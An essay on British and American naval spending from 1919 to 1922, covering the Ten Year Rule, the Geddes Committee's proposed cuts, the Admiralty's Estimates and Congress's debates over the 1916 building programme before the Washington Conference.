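Only the assumption about war became known as the Ten Year Rule. *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009) gives a fuller wording, in which the services were also to assume that they would not need an expeditionary force for a great war. Peden says the rule was meant to help the Chancellor make the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

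In September the Treasury put that year's spending on all the fighting services at £503 million. Meeting the new targets would have meant cutting the navy's spending by 65 per cent and that of the army and air force together by about 77 per cent. The navy's £60 million would not have paid for the navy of 1914, because the 1914–15 Estimates of £51.6 million and the £10 million for new rates of pay came to £61.6 million, before allowing for higher prices.

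The Cabinet adopted the rule in 1919, two years before the government appointed the Geddes Committee in August 1921, though some accounts attribute the rule to that committee. Others blame Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War and Air. Bell (2010) rejects this in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, but holds Churchill responsible for a later change. In 1919 the ten years had a fixed starting point, and governments had to extend the period to keep the assumption. In 1928 Churchill, by then Chancellor, obtained a decision that the ten years would start afresh each day until the government cancelled the rule. Gibbs, in the British official history *Grand Strategy*, also dates the rule's final form to 1928, and its cancellation to 1932. Gamble dates the change to 1929. On either date, the rule did not yet renew automatically at the time of the Washington Conference.

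### Grey's mission to Washington

While ministers were discussing the budget, Lloyd George was trying to persuade Lord Grey, who had been Foreign Secretary when the war began, to go to Washington as a special envoy. Grey would go only if the Cabinet reduced the Navy Estimates and avoided any mention of rivalry with the United States. Lloyd George accepted these terms before consulting his colleagues. Grey had already told Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, that Britain would never build against the United States, however many ships the Americans laid down.

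The decisions of 15 August met Grey's conditions. They did not mention the American fleet, but three days later Long told the Board of Admiralty that Lloyd George meant to exclude it from the naval standard. Within a week of the decisions, the Cabinet approved instructions for Grey to tell the Americans that Britain's naval strength for the following year rested on a standard that did not count the United States as a possible enemy. Britain would show restraint first, in the hope that the Americans would follow.

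Grey sailed in late September, but Wilson was too ill to see him, and nobody else could negotiate in the president's place. Grey wrote to Lloyd George, "The reason for my coming has disappeared." In November the Finance Committee heard that the US Navy was losing men unexpectedly fast and asked Grey to find out what it intended. He replied that the navy had only 107,400 of its authorised 177,500 men and could not become really efficient for at least a year. But the navy meant to keep sixteen modern battleships and twenty-five older ones, and he could get no assurance about its future policy.

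The Admiralty had never accepted the Cabinet's decision to leave the American fleet out of the calculation. In October 1919 the Board argued that earlier governments had excluded the United States only when deciding which two powers might combine against Britain, and had not promised to ignore its navy altogether. Long effectively reversed the exclusion on 17 March 1920, seven months after the Cabinet had made it, by telling the Commons that Britain's navy should not be weaker than any other. This was the One-Power Standard. According to Hansard (1920), he added that the only comparable navy was the American one, and that he hoped the two countries would compete only in making reductions.

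However, Chamberlain was still holding the services to the £135 million ceiling in November 1920, more than a year after Grey's mission failed. He would have had no reason to do so if ministers had set the ceiling only to impress Washington.

### From £171 million to £84 million

The Cabinet's figures were for what the Treasury called a "normal year", but the following years were not normal. Gamble gives the requests and Estimates from before and after the ceiling.

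| Date | What the figure was | Financial year | £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1919 | Admiralty's request | 1919–20 | 171 |
| August 1919 | Cabinet's ceiling | Normal year | 60 |
| October 1919 | Admiralty's proposal | 1920–21 | 75 |
| November 1919 | Revised Estimates, accepted by the Finance Committee | 1919–20 | 158 |
| March 1920 | Estimates presented to Parliament | 1920–21 | 84 |

The Admiralty's October proposal of £75 million exceeded the ceiling only because it included £12 million in costs left over from the war and £4–5 million in separation allowances. The remaining £58–59 million, for the ordinary navy, was just under the ceiling. The proposal would have paid for twenty capital ships in full commission, sixteen in reserve and 126,000 men. Chamberlain complained that the Admiralty was disobeying the Finance Committee, but Gamble thinks that the committee had not allowed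 enough for the remaining costs of the war.

The 1919–20 Estimates fell by only £13 million, and it is hard to say how much of this was due to the August decisions. In October the government claimed savings of £16–21 million compared with the Admiralty's July plans, according to Hansard (1919). The navy had moved five battleships and a battlecruiser into reserve, put another battlecruiser up for sale and cancelled ships under construction. But Gamble gives much of the credit to the Admiralty's own committee on spending, which Long had announced two weeks before the Cabinet adopted the rule. The Cabinet had also acted late, in mid-August, four and a half months into the financial year. By 10 December Parliament had voted the navy £120 million on account (Hansard, 1919), three-quarters of the revised total.

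The 1920–21 Estimates are a better test, because ministers had months to apply the ceiling before the year began. The Estimates exceeded it by 40 per cent, even though they included no new building programme. If they contained the same temporary costs the Admiralty listed in October, ordinary naval spending still made up about £67 million of the total. Chamberlain tried to have more capital ships moved into reserve, but Long refused and agreed only to stockpile less fuel oil.

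Demobilisation explains most of the fall from wartime levels. The navy had 407,317 men at the Armistice and about 180,000 by late July 1919. It planned for no more than 136,000 in 1920–21, compared with 151,000 before the war. About 84 per cent of the planned cut from the Armistice level had taken place before the Cabinet adopted the rule. Warships on order also fell, from 302 at the Armistice to 84 by July. One of the 84 was a capital ship, the *Hood*, and the rest were cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Three weeks before the Cabinet forbade new construction, Long told the Commons that it had practically ceased.

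The Admiralty included £75 million of war costs in its request for 1919–20 and expected only £12 million the following year. If the final Estimates for 1920–21 included the same £12 million, the fall in war costs accounts for £63 million, or 72 per cent, of the £87 million difference between Long's request and those Estimates. The remaining £24 million covers savings from smaller crews, cancelled orders and ships in reserve, as well as any effect of the rule. Demobilisation continued after August, so the rule's own contribution must have been smaller still.

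The Ten Year Rule had some effect on naval spending. On 18 August the Board of Admiralty concluded that the ten-year assumption made new building programmes unnecessary for the next six years. It also agreed to stop work on every ship not due for completion before November. The savings were small, since many of the remaining ships were nearly finished, but the Board made them because of the Cabinet's instructions.

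### Ferris's challenge to the older view

Historians long treated the rule as the Treasury's means of controlling defence spending from 1919 onwards. Stephen Roskill, a historian of the Royal Navy, wrote that the Treasury could defeat a proposal simply by declaring that it conflicted with the rule, and Gamble follows him on this point. Silverman's *The Ten Year Rule* (1971) also linked the Cabinet's initiative to limits on spending. Peden still describes the rule as the guiding principle of defence policy until 1932.

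Ferris's *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (1987) challenged this account. Ferris found that the Treasury did not have almost unlimited power to cut the services in these years, and that the rule had little effect on their policies before 1924. It began to work as historians had supposed only between 1924 and 1926. Bell accepts this and thinks that the rule's effect was modest even later in the decade. In *Strategic Principles and Service Policies, 1919–20* (1989), Ferris writes that the government intended the principles of August 1919 to govern what the services did, but he disagrees with the older historians about whether it succeeded.

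For the navy, the Estimates of March 1920 support Ferris, as does a memorandum Chamberlain wrote that November. He complained that there was no satisfactory evidence that the Admiralty accepted the normal-year figure as a limit. He asked the Cabinet either to agree a fixed sum or to decide how large a navy national defence required, regardless of cost. Chamberlain would not have needed to ask for either if he could already enforce the £60 million ceiling. Ferris explains in *The Politics of Strategic Policy, 1919–26* that the Cabinet set the government's priorities and approved each department's policies. The Treasury could invoke the rule, but it needed other ministers to uphold it.

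The best evidence for the older view is that the navy received no money to start new capital ships in either 1919–20 or 1920–21. But the Admiralty did not formally ask for any until July 1920. David Beatty, who had become First Sea Lord in November 1919, was worried about the American programme by January. Long still left new ships out of the Estimates, probably because Britain had about a year before it needed to begin building. The admirals may also have expected a refusal, in which case the ban worked without being enforced. But in 1920 the Admiralty asked for eight capital ships over two years, in a programme that would have cost £84.5 million, about as much as a full year's Estimates. The Cabinet made no commitment that summer, but in 1921 it authorised four.

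The rule was also a poor answer to the Admiralty's case for new ships, because it gave the Treasury an argument about the danger of war when the dispute was increasingly about Britain's rank. Long himself told the Commons in March 1920 that Britain faced no real risk of a contest for supremacy at sea for some time. The Board was concerned that if Britain built nothing, it would become the second naval power by the end of 1923 and lose prestige, authority and trade as a result. An admiral could believe that there would be no great war for ten years and still want battleships to keep up with the Americans.

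The diplomatic expectations behind the rule also soon proved wrong. According to Ferris (1989), in *Strategic Policy and Diplomacy, 1919–22*, the government had expected Britain to remain secure and achieve its aims abroad. The American withdrawal into isolation made naval cooperation less likely, and ministers came to believe that other countries were challenging Britain's vital interests. The Cabinet had forbidden new construction when it hoped for an agreement with Wilson. When it authorised the four ships, it had no agreement and no sign that the Americans would stop building.

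The Treasury still had some power, and money still mattered. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, points out that governments cut the services' Estimates far more in 1921–22, and again in 1922–24, when by Ferris's account the rule was still weak, than Churchill did as Chancellor between 1925 and 1929. In a review of G. H. Bennett's history of the Royal Navy in these years, Moretz calls the austerity of 1919–22 relative and places the navy's interwar low point in 1931–32.

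## Did the Geddes Axe lead Britain to limit its fleet?

The Geddes Axe came too late to explain why Britain went to the Washington Conference, and it did not cut the four capital ships that Britain gave up there. The government appointed the Geddes Committee in August 1921, a month after the United States had sounded out the other powers about a conference. The committee's report became public on 10 February 1922, four days after the powers signed the treaty. But ministers, officials and newspaper owners had been demanding cuts since well before the committee existed, and their pressure had already delayed the new ships.

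| Date | Economy drive | Capital ships |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1920 | Ministers ask for a plan to cut at least £100 million from the armed services | Lloyd George orders an inquiry before any new building |
| March 1921 | | The government includes money for new ships in the Navy Estimates |
| May 1921 | The Treasury tells departments to cut spending | |
| July 1921 | Departments send in their proposals | The United States suggests a conference |
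| 2–3 August 1921 | The Cabinet agrees to appoint the Geddes Committee | The Commons votes money for four ships |
| November 1921 | | Hughes makes his proposal, and Britain suspends the four contracts |
| December 1921 | The Cabinet receives the secret interim report | The three main powers settle the capital-ship terms |
| February 1922 | The government publishes the report | The five powers sign the treaty |

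### The discussions of December 1920

In November 1920 the Admiralty repeated its request for eight capital ships over two years. It warned that even if work began promptly, the fleet would fall below the One-Power Standard between 1923 and 1925. Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor, had argued two days earlier that a building competition with America would rule out any reduction in naval spending indefinitely.

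A week later, Gamble recounts, the Cabinet's Finance Committee learned that the government was exceeding its normal-year target of £850 million by about £250 million. The revised Estimates for the three armed services came to £255 million. The committee asked the Treasury to draft a cut of at least £100 million as a starting point for talks with the services.

On 7 December, with nobody from the services present, Lloyd George told the same committee that the country had large debts falling due and that only the services offered room for major savings. He then questioned whether the war had justified the Admiralty's faith in capital ships, and proposed an inquiry. Britain would announce that it would not begin a large programme until the inquiry was complete, and he thought the Americans would probably defer theirs while they waited. The Cabinet agreed the next day. Lloyd George announced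 the inquiry in the Commons on 13 December, as the Hawera & Normanby Star's *British Navy* (1920) reported.

Gamble takes the inquiry as evidence that the Cabinet was losing confidence in the battleship. In the public debate over its value, Percy Scott, a retired admiral and gunnery expert, declared the battleship dead, and *The Times* printed essays by another admiral who thought capital ships could do nothing to protect merchant shipping from submarines. But Lloyd George first raised the matter in a finance committee, eight days after that committee had asked for £100 million of cuts. The immediate benefit of an inquiry was delay, and doubts about the battleship gave ministers a respectable reason for not paying for it.

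Lloyd George was not ready to give up Britain's naval lead. In the strategic discussions that month, he called the American challenge "the most important and the most difficult" question his government had faced, and said that a decision to compete would be its biggest since 1914. Britain would be competing against "the greatest resources in the world". Yet according to The National Interest, he also said he would pawn his shirt rather than let America dominate the seas.

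Hansard (1921) lists the inquiry's members by office. They included the First Lord, the First Sea Lord, the Colonial Secretary (Winston Churchill), the President of the Board of Trade (Sir Robert Horne) and the Minister of Transport (Sir Eric Geddes). Horne became Chancellor that spring, and in the summer he appointed Geddes to find savings. By then, both men had heard the case for and against the battleship.

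In January the *Daily Chronicle* claimed prematurely that the inquiry had decided against big ships because of their cost, as the *Otago Daily Times* noted. Beatty had refused to back down, and Churchill supported him, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history website. Hansard (1921) records that on 22 February Andrew Bonar Law, the Leader of the House, said the question was still under consideration. In March the government put £2.5 million into the Navy Estimates to begin replacing old ships, so the demand for economy had delayed the programme but not stopped it.

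### The campaign against waste

The brothers Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere led the newspaper campaign against government spending. Their *Daily Mail*, *Times* and *Daily Mirror* seem to have had nearly half the circulation of London's morning papers in 1921 (McDonald, 1989, *The Geddes Committee and the Formulation of Public Expenditure Policy, 1921–1922*). Rothermere attacked "squandermania", including "the folly of the big battleship". This was awkward for the Admiralty, because conservative newspapers usually supported naval spending.

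Rothermere's Anti-Waste League won three by-elections, at Dover, Hertford and St George's, Westminster. Two of the seats had belonged to Conservative supporters of Lloyd George's coalition. In June 1921 Lloyd George effectively abandoned Christopher Addison, the minister most closely associated with expensive social programmes, apparently because he feared a revolt by his Conservative allies.

Lloyd George offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty. Rothermere declined, and the job went to Lord Lee of Fareham, with instructions to cut naval spending. Lloyd George told Lee that, if necessary, "the Sea Lords must be told to go to hell".

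In a circular of 13 May 1921, the Treasury asked departments to save £113 million. They offered £75 million, but the Committee on National Expenditure later complained that many of these savings came automatically from lower prices and wages or from the end of war costs. The Admiralty's provisional Navy Estimates for 1922–23 were only £1.3 million below the previous year's, a cut of less than 2 per cent.

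Leo Amery, who answered for the Admiralty in the Commons, later explained why the fall was so small. The Admiralty had found gross savings of £15.3 million, of which about £6 million came from lower prices and wages and from clearing war liabilities. But it expected to earn £3.5 million less from selling surplus ships and stores, and it now had to pay for a full year's work on four new capital ships, which used up most of what it had saved elsewhere.

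Lloyd George answered the critics by appointing a committee of businessmen under Geddes, a former railway manager who had been First Lord of the Admiralty during the war. Of the other four members, two came from the railways and two from shipping. Some ministers objected to letting outsiders examine their spending, but the Cabinet agreed to the committee on 2 August. The brothers' newspapers gave it an equivocal welcome, and McDonald suggests that economy was not the brothers' only concern. Horne soon raised the savings target from £113 million to £175 million, which left the committee £100 million to find.

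### The vote for four ships

On 3 August, the day after the Cabinet agreed to appoint the committee, Amery asked the Commons for money to begin the four ships. Of the £2.5 million in that year's Estimates, he assigned about £2.1 million to the ships and their guns. The rest was for a minelayer, an experimental submarine and changes at the torpedo factory. *Naval Estimates*, a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the House had passed the vote. The headline of another cable, *Britain's Navy*, mentioned former prime minister H. H. Asquith's doubts.

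Amery insisted that Britain was only replacing obsolete ships. He admitted that the government was taking a risk by building so few, since the fleet might for a time be weaker than a rival's. He thought the risk was justified by the financial and international situation and by the wish to avoid a new arms race. So money had already limited the British programme, at least by the government's own account.

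He also answered the objection that Britain should wait for the conference. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1921), he expected the powers to discuss how to stop their programmes from growing further, and thought it unlikely that any would scrap ships already built or under construction. Since Japan and the United States were so far ahead, he argued, laying down four British ships "cannot affect in any way the problem before that conference".

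Amery was trying to win a vote, so he had reason to play down any conflict between the ships and the conference. But he said much the same in March 1922, when he no longer had to defend the ships. The government, he said, had hoped that the Washington conference might prevent new American and Japanese programmes and perhaps stop some ships on which little work had been done. It had not imagined that the conference could affect Britain's first four replacement ships, or even its first eight. If he was right, ministers accepted the American invitation to avoid the cost of a longer naval race, rather than to avoid paying for the ships they had just ordered.

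### What the Geddes Committee proposed

The committee was to recommend "all possible reductions" in departmental spending. The Cabinet still decided questions of policy, though the committee could point out what a change of policy would save. The committee therefore made no comment on the £11.8 million for the four suspended ships in the navy's £81.2 million provisional Estimates, and examined only the remaining £70 million or so.

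The Geddes committee was struck by the number of men in the navy. It compared the Admiralty's figures for 1914 and 1921–22, which showed where sailors would serve in a war. The number of men assigned to fighting ships had fallen by more than a third, but the number in support vessels and shore posts had risen.

| Where men would serve in war | 1914 | 1921–22 | Committee's allowance, 1922–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
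| Fighting ships | 109,500 | 71,170 | 68,600 |
| Support vessels, shore posts and coastguard | 24,700 | 36,680 | 15,800 |
| Cadets and boys in training | 8,800 | 5,800 | 4,000 |
| Others | 7,300 | 9,050 | – |
| **Total** | **150,300** | **122,700** | **88,400** |

The committee gave the Admiralty every man it wanted for the fighting ships. That number was 37 per cent below the 1914 figure, so the committee also cut most support and shore posts by 37 per cent. It removed officers' servants as well, bringing the total down to 86,600 from the 121,600 the Admiralty had requested.

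The committee also wanted to abolish two shore commands left over from the war, sell several yachts and run down stocks. The navy planned to spend almost £2 million on ammunition in a single year, although the committee calculated that it already had enough shells to last twenty years at the rate it had fired them during the war. The committee also found that the naval college at Dartmouth had 529 staff for 445 cadets.

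The committee recommended cutting the Estimates by a total of £21 million, from £81 million to £60 million, which was also the Cabinet's ceiling in 1919. It said the cut did not include any savings from the Washington conference, and offered further estimates if the powers agreed on something like the American proposal. It also suggested that the government discuss with its naval advisers whether to sell some existing capital ships or move them into reserve, but did not count any savings from this in the £21 million. The £60 million therefore still included the money for the four new ships, and Britain could have gone on building them if the conference had failed and the Cabinet had adopted the report in full.

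### The Admiralty's reply

The Admiralty published a hostile memorandum a few hours after the report appeared. Lee was returning from Washington by sea, so Amery took responsibility. The idea seems to have been Beatty's. *Economy in the Navy* (1922), a London correspondent's report in the Evening Post, says Beatty argued that asking for permission would bring delay and probably a refusal. The memorandum was already in print, and the Admiralty hurried the printers to have it out that evening.

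According to the memorandum, the committee's detailed proposals could save at most £14 million. The other £7 million had no basis except "the general desire to obtain a striking result". To find it, the Admiralty would have had to cut the remaining £11 million of its adjustable spending by more than 60 per cent. The committee had also left out men who would be ill or travelling to and from foreign stations when a war began.

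In the Commons on 16 March, Amery attacked the manpower calculation in more detail (Hansard, 1922). In 1914 the navy had a large reserve fleet, and would have emptied its training schools to crew it when war broke out. By 1922 it had scrapped most of those ships and could leave the schools staffed. This made the shore establishments look larger in wartime on paper, even though the navy needed much the same share of its men ashore in peace. Amery calculated that, by the committee's method, Japan had 33,000 unnecessary men out of 82,000, and the United States almost 60,000.

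This was a good criticism of the method, and the Chancellor largely accepted it. Horne found no error in the committee's arithmetic but told the Commons on 1 March that its conclusion did not follow (Hansard, 1922). The war had shown the value of small craft, he argued, so there was no reason to keep them in the same proportion to the battle fleet as in 1914. But Amery weakened his own case. He called the whole surplus a "statistical delusion", then announced that the navy would lose 20,000 officers and men, leaving 98,000, explaining that the Washington agreements allowed the Admiralty to keep the fleet less ready for immediate war. Since the navy could accept this cut within weeks of the treaty, it probably had more room for economy than the memorandum suggested.

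The quarrel over publication faded quickly. The *Daily Mail* warned that parliamentary control of spending would end if the Admiralty could bypass ministers and appeal to the public. Chamberlain, by then Leader of the House, admitted that he had first read the memorandum in the newspapers (Hansard, 1922). But he said that the Cabinet had given departments general permission to answer the report, and he had the memorandum circulated to Parliament. Geddes wrote to Horne that his committee had checked its work and could not find the alleged errors.

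### The Navy Estimates for 1922–23

The final Navy Estimates for 1922–23 were £64.9 million, £16.3 million below the provisional figure. Chamberlain set out the savings in a Commons answer on 18 May 1922 (Hansard 1922).

| | £ |
|---|---|
| Fall from the provisional Estimates | 16,300,100 |
| Add: new pension costs caused by the reduction in men | 3,054,800 |
| Reduction before those costs | 19,354,900 |
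| Subtract: saving from stopping the four ships | 11,095,300 |
| Remaining reduction | 8,259,600 |

Chamberlain added the pension costs back because they hid part of the saving. Dismissing a sailor reduced the wage bill, but the navy had to compensate him, and those payments appeared in the same year's Estimates.

Chamberlain's £11.1 million saving on the ships was slightly less than the £11.8 million that the committee had set aside, because the Admiralty now wanted £721,000 to start on the two smaller battleships that the treaty allowed. The saving made up 57 per cent of the reduction before pension costs. Some of it was only postponed spending, since the Admiralty did not plan to lay down the replacements until the beginning of 1923 and most of their cost would come later.

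Ministers had already given Parliament several other versions.

| Minister and date | Total reduction | Credited to Washington | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne, 1 March | £21 million | £11 million, including savings on oil | £10 million |
| Amery, 16 March | £19.8 million | £15.2 million | £4.6 million |
| Chamberlain, 15 May | £16 million | £11 million | £5 million |
| Chamberlain, 18 May | £19.4 million | £11.1 million | £8.3 million |

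Chamberlain's two answers are consistent. On 15 May he gave the reduction before adding back what he called terminal charges, which included compensation for the dismissed men (Hansard, 1922). Three days later he included the pension costs.

Amery's figures, which are rounded and add up to £19.8 million, differ from Chamberlain's mainly in which savings are attributed to the treaty. Amery attributed to it about £3.9 million saved through smaller crews, less fuel, fewer stores and similar economies, because he thought the better international situation had made them possible. If these are counted with the non-treaty savings instead, that category rises to about £8.5 million, close to Chamberlain's £8.3 million.

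Horne's £21 million is harder to explain. He was comparing the Admiralty's offer with the provisional Estimates, but his total is close to Amery's figure of £20.8 million for the fall in naval spending, excluding pensions, since the previous year's Estimates. Horne may have confused the two starting points, or the Admiralty may have offered slightly more than it finally delivered.

Geddes apparently claimed that the government had made only £4 million of the £21 million in cuts he proposed. When William Wedgwood Benn, a Liberal member, asked about this, Chamberlain accused him of trying to provoke a quarrel and did not say whether the figure was wrong. The figure is close to Amery's £4.6 million, but both men had reason to prefer a low number. Geddes was complaining that the government had ignored his advice, and Amery wanted to show that the Admiralty had wasted little before the conference.

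All these comparisons begin with provisional Estimates that included a large sum for ships Britain had hardly started. Measured against the 1921–22 Estimates instead, the total fell by £17.6 million, and by Amery's reckoning less than £1.25 million of that came from the change in spending on capital ships. Most of the fall came from lower prices, fewer men and economies the Admiralty had begun in the summer of 1921. The treaty's main effect on the budget was to prevent new ships from using up those savings.

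### How the treaty helped the axe

The treaty probably contributed more to the Geddes Axe than the reverse. Horne told the Commons that even the government's limited naval cuts were possible only because of the success at Washington, and that without it Britain would have had to provide for a more dangerous world. McDonald also thinks that cancelling the ships may have helped the Admiralty to accept some of the committee's cuts. The cancelled ships and smaller oil reserves made up £12 million, almost a fifth, of the £64 million in savings that the government announced across all departments. Neither was part of the committee's own total.

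Chamberlain warned against separating the two sources too sharply, because the Cabinet had both in mind when it settled the Estimates. This is a fair account of February 1922, but it cannot apply to the previous summer, when the government decided to attend the conference, or to November, when Lloyd George quickly approved Hughes's proposal, because the committee had not yet reported.

The earlier pressure to cut spending is a better explanation, but it had not been enough to stop the ships. By August 1921 the government faced a slump, a hostile press and a Treasury demand for cuts, yet it still asked Parliament for money to build them. Gamble's explanation has the same difficulty, since the Cabinet doubted the value of battleships but still ordered four. He adds that the Imperial Conference of 1921 had ended any hope that the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire such as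 Canada and Australia, would support a building programme, which left British taxpayers to pay for it.

Hughes offered Britain a way to stop building without falling behind the Americans, which no British committee could do. The government had been willing to cut men, stores and dockyards on its own, but not to become the second naval power. Amery took the same position after the treaty. He told the Commons in March 1922 that the navy could make no more large savings unless Britain abandoned the One-Power Standard, apart from any that lower prices or further disarmament abroad might allow.

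## Why did Congress turn against the cost of the 1916 programme?

By 1921 the United States had finished one capital ship of the 1916 programme and spent $330 million on fifteen others that were still incomplete. The German fleet was gone, federal revenue was falling, and voters were complaining about wartime taxes. Congress gave the Navy much less money than the Navy had requested, and asked President Warren Harding to negotiate a naval reduction with Britain and Japan. But Congress never stopped the programme, and the Act of July 1921 that contained this request also funded another year's work on the ships.

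### What the programme cost

Svonavec recounts in *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* that in 1916 Congress expected to spend a little over $500 million on nearly 200 ships over three years. By November 1921 the fifteen unfinished capital ships had used up two-thirds of that amount. At British prices, finishing them would have cost another $220 million, bringing their total cost to about $550 million. That was at least as much as Congress had expected to pay for the whole programme, including submarines and supply ships.

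The programme's cost rose partly because the war delayed most of the work on the big ships until 1919–21, when prices were highest. American consumer prices rose by about four-fifths between 1916 and 1920. Warships had also become larger since Jutland, and it is hard to tell how much of the extra cost came from prices and how much from new designs.

The cost could have been higher still. According to Beiriger, a second three-year programme was expected in 1919, once the Navy had completed the first. Woodrow Wilson's administration announced one in late 1918 but dropped it during the peace negotiations in Paris. If Congress had approved it, the country would have been paying for two programmes at once, because the Navy had hardly begun the first programme's capital ships.

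Even one programme was difficult to fit into the Navy's budget. In December 1920 Josephus Daniels, Wilson's navy secretary, wanted $600 million for the coming year, but in April 1921 the House of Representatives voted only $396 million for the entire Navy. Finishing the fifteen ships in three years would have taken more than half of that sum on the highest estimate and less than a fifth on the lowest.

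### The opponents of 1916

In 1916, support in the House for a large fleet was weaker than the almost unanimous vote for its naval bill suggests. The bill contained no battleships, and Republicans lost by six votes when they tried to restore the administration's full programme. Svonavec attributes their defeat to an alliance between Lemuel Padgett, the chairman of the naval committee, and a "Little Navy" group, mostly Democrats from the South and the Midwest.

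This group was already using many of the arguments that came back in 1921. Claude Kitchin, the Democratic leader in the House, feared that the programme would make other countries arm and eventually burden American taxpayers unreasonably. Walter Hensley of Missouri had persuaded the House in 1913 to support a one-year halt to American battleship building, but the Senate never considered his resolution. He argued that the government could spend the savings elsewhere or leave the money with taxpayers. In 1916 he drafted an amendment to the naval bill that called for a disarmament conference after the war, with American construction suspended while it met.

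Padgett objected instead that it was unwise, and perhaps illegal, for one Congress to bind later ones to a programme lasting several years. The Senate overruled him, but its three-year plan still depended on Congress voting the money each year, which became a practical problem for the Navy once opinion in Congress changed.

Some of the programme's leading critics in 1921 had supported it five years earlier. William Borah of Idaho and Irvine Lenroot of Wisconsin, both Progressive Republicans, had backed the larger Senate version. Borah had feared that failing to strengthen the Navy would make the country look weak and invite war. By 1920 the war that had alarmed him was over, and the fleet he had voted for cost much more than he had been told, so his change of mind is hard to explain by pacifism alone.

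The programme had also grown beyond what some of its supporters wanted. In February 1916 Benjamin Tillman, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's naval committee, told Wilson that the United States should have the second-largest navy in the world. Beiriger quotes his warning that entering a naval race with Britain would be "a fatal blunder". By 1921 the programme was on course to give the United States far more new capital ships than Britain had.

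### Borah's resolution

In December 1920 Borah proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to halve their naval building for five years. An editorial in The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, welcomed the plan as an answer to Japan's objection to the disarmament discussed in the League of Nations. Japan had refused to bind itself while the United States, which had stayed out of the League, was proposing to double its naval spending. Borah's plan would bind the Americans without requiring them to join the League.

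Daniels drew the opposite conclusion from America's absence from the League, telling the House naval committee that the country faced dangers outside it and therefore needed the largest navy. According to the editorial, he called a five-year halt in construction a "blunder worse than a crime". The editorial questioned his view because Britain and Japan had already signalled that they would disarm if the United States did.

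Borah's plan was much milder than the treaty of 1922. It would have slowed construction, whereas Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, proposed to scrap ships. It would also have disadvantaged Britain, which had no capital ships under construction in December 1920. If each country had halved its building, the United States and Japan would still have added new ships while Britain added none. An equal percentage cut would have saved money without settling how large each fleet should be.

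The Senate's naval committee followed what it understood to be Harding's wishes and rejected Borah's proposal on 4 May 1921, according to JFK+50's *PRESIDENT WILL NOT BE EMBARRASSED BY THE HOUSE* (2021), a post on a history blog. Borah then turned to the annual naval appropriation bill, which went from the Navy Department through the committees and floors of both houses to the president, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938). The Navy could not run without this bill, so any clause Borah attached to it was likely to become law.

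### The naval bill of 1921

In February 1921 the House passed a naval bill that included money for the 1916 ships, but the Senate had not passed it when that Congress ended on 4 March, so the new Congress had to start again. The Evening Post's *U.S. APPROPRIATIONS* (1921) reported that the House passed a bill for $396 million in late April, after defeating every proposal for disarmament.

By 16 May the Senate had not voted on a single provision of the bill, because Borah and William King, a Democrat, were leading an attack on it and gaining supporters, according to the New Zealand Herald's *OBSTRUCTION IN SENATE*. Borah concentrated on manpower, asking why the US Navy needed 20,000 more men than the British, who had possessions all over the world to protect.

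He lost that argument on 24 May, when the Senate voted 45 to 23 to keep 120,000 men. JFK+50's *SENATE TEST VOTE ASSURES A "GREAT NAVY"* (2021) takes the result from the *New York Tribune*, which called it a victory for supporters of a great navy. The Senate's figure was 20,000 men higher than the House's, and Lenroot estimated that the extra men would cost $25 million to $30 million. The Senate's bill was nearly $500 million, about $100 million more than the House's, so the extra men accounted for less than a third of the difference.

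Yet within a week of that vote, the Senate unanimously accepted Borah's amendment, which authorised and requested the president to invite Britain and Japan to discuss naval limits. The House agreed about a month later. The amendment kept the five-year period but dropped the 50 per cent cut, leaving the three governments to decide the size of the reduction. This made it easier to support, since a senator could vote for talks without voting against any particular ship.

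| 1921 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | House passes the naval bill | 217–15 (Evening Post) |
| 24 May | Senate keeps 120,000 men | 45–23 (JFK+50) |
| Late May | Senate adopts Borah's amendment | Unanimous (Hansard (1921)) |
| 29 June | House accepts a naval aviation bureau | 201–123 (Voteview's *67th Congress > House > Vote 56*) |
| About the end of June | House adopts Borah's amendment | 330–4 (Papers Past) |
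| 6 July | Senate approves the final bill | 43–7 (Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*) |

Voteview, a database of congressional votes, gives the official results for the aviation bureau and the final bill. The other counts come from news reports, including the count of 330 to 4, which is from a press cable in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

Neither house came close to refusing the Navy its money, but only 232 of the 435 members of the House voted on the bill in April, compared with 334 on Borah's amendment requesting talks. In the Senate, 50 of 96 members voted on the final bill. Members missed votes for many reasons, including travel and informal arrangements with opponents who were also absent, so turnout is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. Still, the request for talks seems to have been at least as popular as the appropriation.

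Members who wanted a strong navy had also become careful about money. On 29 June the House considered a Senate amendment about the records of men who had served in the Navy during the war. Fred Britten of Illinois proposed spending $50,000 on the work. Thomas Butler, who had led the fight for the full programme in 1916 and now chaired the House naval committee, insisted that $25,000 was enough. He accused the Navy's clerks of loafing and declared, "It is time for work, not talk", according to the Congressional Record (1921), the official report of debates.

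Such cuts were not always final. Patrick Kelley of Michigan pointed out that if the $25,000 ran out, the Navy Department could return to Butler's committee and ask for more. Congress often had to add money late. In mid-June it was still completing a bill to cover shortfalls in the financial year ending two weeks later, as the Congressional Record (1921) shows.

The naval bill became law on 12 July. It financed the year to 30 June 1922, and its final total had to lie between the House's $396 million and the Senate's figure of nearly $500 million. Even the Senate's figure was about a sixth below what Daniels had wanted, and the House's was a third below. Congress also settled for far fewer sailors than the 177,500 authorised in 1919, though the Navy had never recruited that many in peacetime. These cuts did not stop work on the capital ships, and all fifteen were still under construction when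 Hughes offered to scrap them in November, more than four months into that financial year.

### Taxes, farms and doubts about the battleship

Voters' demands for lower taxes are easy to find in the records of Congress. On 29 April, the day the Senate learned that the House had passed the naval bill, the Congressional Record listed petitions against federal taxes on soft drinks, musical instruments and the weak beer still legal under Prohibition. Business clubs in Michigan and Florida asked for relief for former servicemen. A petition from Massachusetts called for limiting the Army to 150,000 men.

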